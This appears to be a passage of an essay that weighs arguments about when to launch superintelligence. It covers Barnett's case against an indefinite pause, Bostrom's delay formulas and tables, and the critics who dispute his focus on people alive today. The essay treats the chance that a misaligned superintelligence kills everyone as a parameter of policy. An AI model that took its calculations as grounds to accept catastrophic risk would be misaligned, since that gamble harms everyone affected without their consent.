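1. Two equally large galaxies full of people are worth exactly twice as much as one.
2. Replacing everyone alive with a different set of people would not be a significant loss in itself.
3. A delay doesn't change how valuable the eventual civilisation will be.
4. Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now.

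He attacks the third assumption most directly. Over a million years, culture and biology could change our descendants' values as much as an alignment failure would change an AI's. People who worry that human values are fragile should therefore worry about a very long delay too. This is a good argument against waiting a million years, but people's values are unlikely to change beyond recognition in ten or twenty years.

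The case for a short delay doesn't depend on an astronomically large future either. Suppose humanity would last only 1,000 years after a successful launch. The ten-year delay in the worked example raises the chance of that future by seven percentage points, which would be worth about 70 years on average.

The fourth assumption matters more. If we value each later year 3% less than the one before, delaying the benefits of superintelligence by ten years reduces their value by about 26%. The same delay raises the chance of getting them by about 9%, from 80% to 87%. Someone who discounts the future at this rate, and thinks life after superintelligence would be vastly better than life today, should prefer to launch at once. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats people as less important for being born later. The second assumption is also contentious, because many people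 alive today would die during a delay.

The argument is also difficult to apply to AI because a misaligned superintelligence could itself spread through the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave them empty. An impartial utilitarian might not consider that AI's future wasted if it contained happy, conscious machines.

Readers who replied to Barnett's essay mostly disputed how it applied to real proposals. One said that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from temporary pauses. Barnett accepted that short pauses might be worthwhile and said he was arguing mainly against an indefinite one. Another reader thought that even a decades-long pause would be a good bet if it had a 20% chance of making us 80% sure that AI was safe.

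That reader was assuming a much higher launch risk than Barnett does. In his essay, Barnett says he would prefer even a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he expects ordinary commercial training to make most advanced AI systems more ethical than most people. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 5% a year, he would have no reason to wait under the rule if this kept the launch risk below 2%. Someone who put the launch risk at 90% would conclude, applying the same rule and figures, that humanity should wait for more than 70 years.

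## When "everyone dies anyway" refers to people alive today

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay rule puts the best launch date 46 years away, and many people alive today would die before then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest of us will die within a few decades.

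Both slogans say that everyone dies, but they describe different events, as the five blanks show.

| Blank | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bostrom's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | Nobody builds it |
| Loss | Everyone dies, and nobody is born afterwards | Each person now alive dies, but their descendants can live on |
| Deadline | Some time after somebody builds it | Within about a century |
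| Probability | Close to certain | Close to certain |
| Alternative | Building it much later, by better methods | Building it reasonably soon |

Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, yet the world now has about six times as many people as it did then. So Bostrom's sentence isn't evidence for the no-AI claim.

### Who the patient is

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play roulette stays safe, but people will go on dying of disease and old age if they decline to build superintelligence. He prefers to compare the choice to a heart patient's decision about surgery. Whether and when to have the operation depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

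The comparison with surgery works well if the patient is an individual person, whose condition is fatal. If the patient is the human species, the untreated disease is the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, which looks much less urgent. Based on the superforecasters' estimates of those other risks, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 9,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to look for a safer way to build AI.

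Bostrom says he is writing about individual people. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work an analysis from an impersonal view, which would also count people who might come to exist. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

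Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine can hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

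If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of another 1,400 years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than 40, but in 97 cases out of 100 everyone would die at once.

The result depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds. If it added only 20 years, the condition would be

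(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40

and the highest risk that still raised life expectancy would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would go back up to 67%.

In this calculation, extinction counts only as the loss of 40 years for each person now alive. People who would have been born later are left out. Bostrom adds in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so killing 97% of people for certain counts the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone.

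### The best delay for people alive today

A launch could also wait until safety research has made it less dangerous. Bostrom's next model balances that gain against the people who die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research lowers it, *m*₀ a person's yearly risk of death now, and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. The best delay in years is

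ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40 and *m*₁ at 1 in 1,400, and his formula then gives these delays:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
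| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

The delays run to decades only when the danger is very high and safety research is slow.

### The same danger with a different answer

The 46-year delay comes from the earlier worked example, in which the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year. If we keep those figures but replace the 0.1% background risk with a person's yearly risk of death, 2.5% (1 in 40), the best delay drops to zero. The first year of research would improve the chance of a successful launch by only 1.25% in relative terms, half the person's 2.5% risk of dying during that year.

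| Launch date | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that an average person alive today lives through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% | 80% |
| In 10 years | 87% | 68% |
| In 46 years | 94% | 31% |

Both columns use the same danger from AI and the same danger of human extinction from other causes, and differ only in who has to survive. Someone who fears extinction should prefer the bottom row, while someone who wants to be alive for the launch should prefer the top one.

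The case for launching at once also depends on superintelligence doing far more than curing a few diseases. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the best delay in this example would be nearly 12 years.

The assumed death rate matters as well. If 1 in 40 of the world's 8 billion people died each year, that would be about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom gives. A constant risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. At the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the delay rule would recommend waiting about eight years, or somewhat less because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. On these figures, even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason for a short delay.

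### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. For a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the simple model gives a best delay of 8.8 years. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, his formulas give a delay of about 15 years, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to about six years.

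He then allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. A moderate aversion to such gambles, in line with health economists' estimates, brings the best delay back to about nine years.

Expecting a better life after the launch strengthens the case for launching at once only to a limited extent, because it also gives more reason to improve the odds of getting that life. With the same discounting and the same rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify launching at once only if the risk were already below about 52%.

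Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly towards a system capable of superintelligence, then be prepared to pause before deploying it at full scale. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, and in many of his scenarios the best pause there lasts months or a few years. In one scenario where the system would normally be five years away, the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

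Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is. In this model, the risk starts somewhere between 1% and 99%, and the developer runs a test each time research has lowered it by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that point. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this helps only if the people in charge act on the results. OpenAI's response to the June alert about its agents shows that they may not.

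Bostrom's view of a pause also depends on who imposes it. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its head start to work on safety, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he says the leaders are at most a few months ahead. Governments could impose a longer pause, but it might outlast its purpose. The danger of a permanent halt is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because development couldn't continue anywhere. He says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

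People would also disagree about the best launch date. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for years at very little risk. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch. The conclusion would change if people gained little from living past 70, since the old would then have little to gain and the young would have the most to lose. He rejects that idea, arguing that old age seems less worth having today largely because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove.

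### Whether the slogan equivocates

Bostrom's calculations don't change the meaning of "everyone" partway through. The paper's subtitle refers to "existing people", the abstract states this restriction, and every model measures the lives of people alive now.

The prose around the calculations is less precise about whose lives are at stake. Bostrom uses the slogan in the introduction to answer a book about extinction, before he explains the person-affecting view. In the conclusion, he says the world isn't safe without superintelligence because of other catastrophic risks and the high rate of individual sickness and death. He then calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating whose lives he means. Someone who read only these passages could easily think he was comparing two ways for humanity to end.

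Bostrom has since used the slogan in an interview with Steven Levy of Wired, which Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes. He says that if nobody builds AI, it is "even more probable" that everyone dies, because that has been "the experience for the last several 100,000 years". Levy objects that if AI kills everyone, no more people are born, which is a big difference. Bostrom replies that he has been very concerned about that, but that in his paper he asks what would be best for the people who exist now.

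That answer is clear, but it came only after Levy objected. The history Bostrom appeals to also supports the opposite conclusion about the species. Everyone born more than about 120 years ago has died, but humanity has survived for a few hundred thousand years, which is the best evidence that its natural risk of extinction is low.

News reports have mostly kept the restriction to people alive today, though not always prominently. The Brazilian magazine Exame published two articles on the same day. The headline of *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) says that everyone dies anyway and that a philosopher who feared AI is now betting on it to save humanity. The article explains only further down that he analyses the question for people who exist today. *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026) explains the 97% calculation, then says that it applies at least from the viewpoint of people already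 alive. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, which covers a later podcast appearance, also says that he focuses mainly on people alive today.

The restriction disappears in *AI tiêu diệt loài người?*, an article on the Vietnamese news site CafeF. It quotes Bostrom as calling natural death a common death sentence for humanity, then says that AI is a worthwhile gamble even though it might bring humanity closer to extinction "sooner". That word implies that extinction is coming anyway, so a claim about individuals dying has become a claim that humanity will go extinct without AI. Bostrom's paper uses the phrase "universal death sentence" when describing the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would be far worse than such a sentence.

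### The objection about killing 97% of people

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to the footnote about fractions. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Most people would find this monstrous, yet the first calculation treats it the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the launch is worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children.

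Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said his later models include some of what it leaves out. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people would also object that the lottery leaves a few people with everything and the rest dead, even if everyone had the same chance.

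He is right about what the calculation shows, but the distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing. It could apply to a government that decides not to ban AI, but a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

The reader also pointed out that the best launch time in the later models can still carry a large risk. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time in the simple timing model is after 8.8 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. People alive today could then expect to live 774 more years. If they waited 63 years, until the risk had fallen to 2%, they could expect about 317. That is still nearly eight times as long as they would have without superintelligence, although about four in five of them would die before the launch.

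### Future generations and consent

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He finds this very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier papers, including "Astronomical Waste", helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. Häggström suspects that the omission works as a "deniability clause". Policymakers could take the conclusions as advice, but if critics called them reckless, Bostrom could say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

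In the online discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to examine the parts separately. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already long, and he said he might never get round to it.

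Philosophers often work this way, and Bostrom could fairly point out that his earlier papers focused on the impersonal view. But a policymaker who wants to know when to launch superintelligence needs both analyses, and Häggström is right that adding the missing one could reverse the advice.

Even a little concern for later generations makes a large difference. In the example where people launch at a 32% risk of extinction, they can expect 774 more years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years instead of nine, and the risk would fall to about 16%.

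Most people probably do care whether there are future generations. One critic in the discussion asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. If only the length and quality of existing lives count, almost nothing would be lost, but practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That is good evidence that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to having no future generations.

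A person-affecting view can count the wish that humanity should outlast us, because the people who have it are alive today. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake. His models leave out the wish for humanity to outlast us, which has no opposing wish to offset it.

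Supporters of the person-affecting view also have a serious argument. One wrote that if we count every person who might ever live, the eight billion people alive now become a rounding error, and that no acceptable morality treats them that way. Anyone who agrees can still give humanity's survival some weight without letting it outweigh everything else.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently once they were old or ill.

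The surgery analogy strengthens the complaint, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission. A decision to build AI would apply to all eight billion people at once, though by Bostrom's own account they would want it built at different times. A higher average life expectancy doesn't settle who may decide for those who would refuse.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

"If nobody builds it, everyone dies" also assumes that nothing else will greatly extend people's lives soon. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could make the best launch date considerably later. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could still expect to be alive then.

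He models the extreme case, in which the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a system capable of superintelligence exists. The best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically if people value each year 3% less than the one before. At half that discount rate, the best pause is sometimes much longer.

One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are. The criticism is fair, because even imperfect treatments could matter. In the example with a 20% launch risk, if medicine halved the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 1.25%, people alive today would be at the point where waiting starts to benefit them.

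Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that it has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counts this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. The same possibility could also be a reason for a longer pause, since specialised systems might keep improving medicine while developers held back the more dangerous ones.
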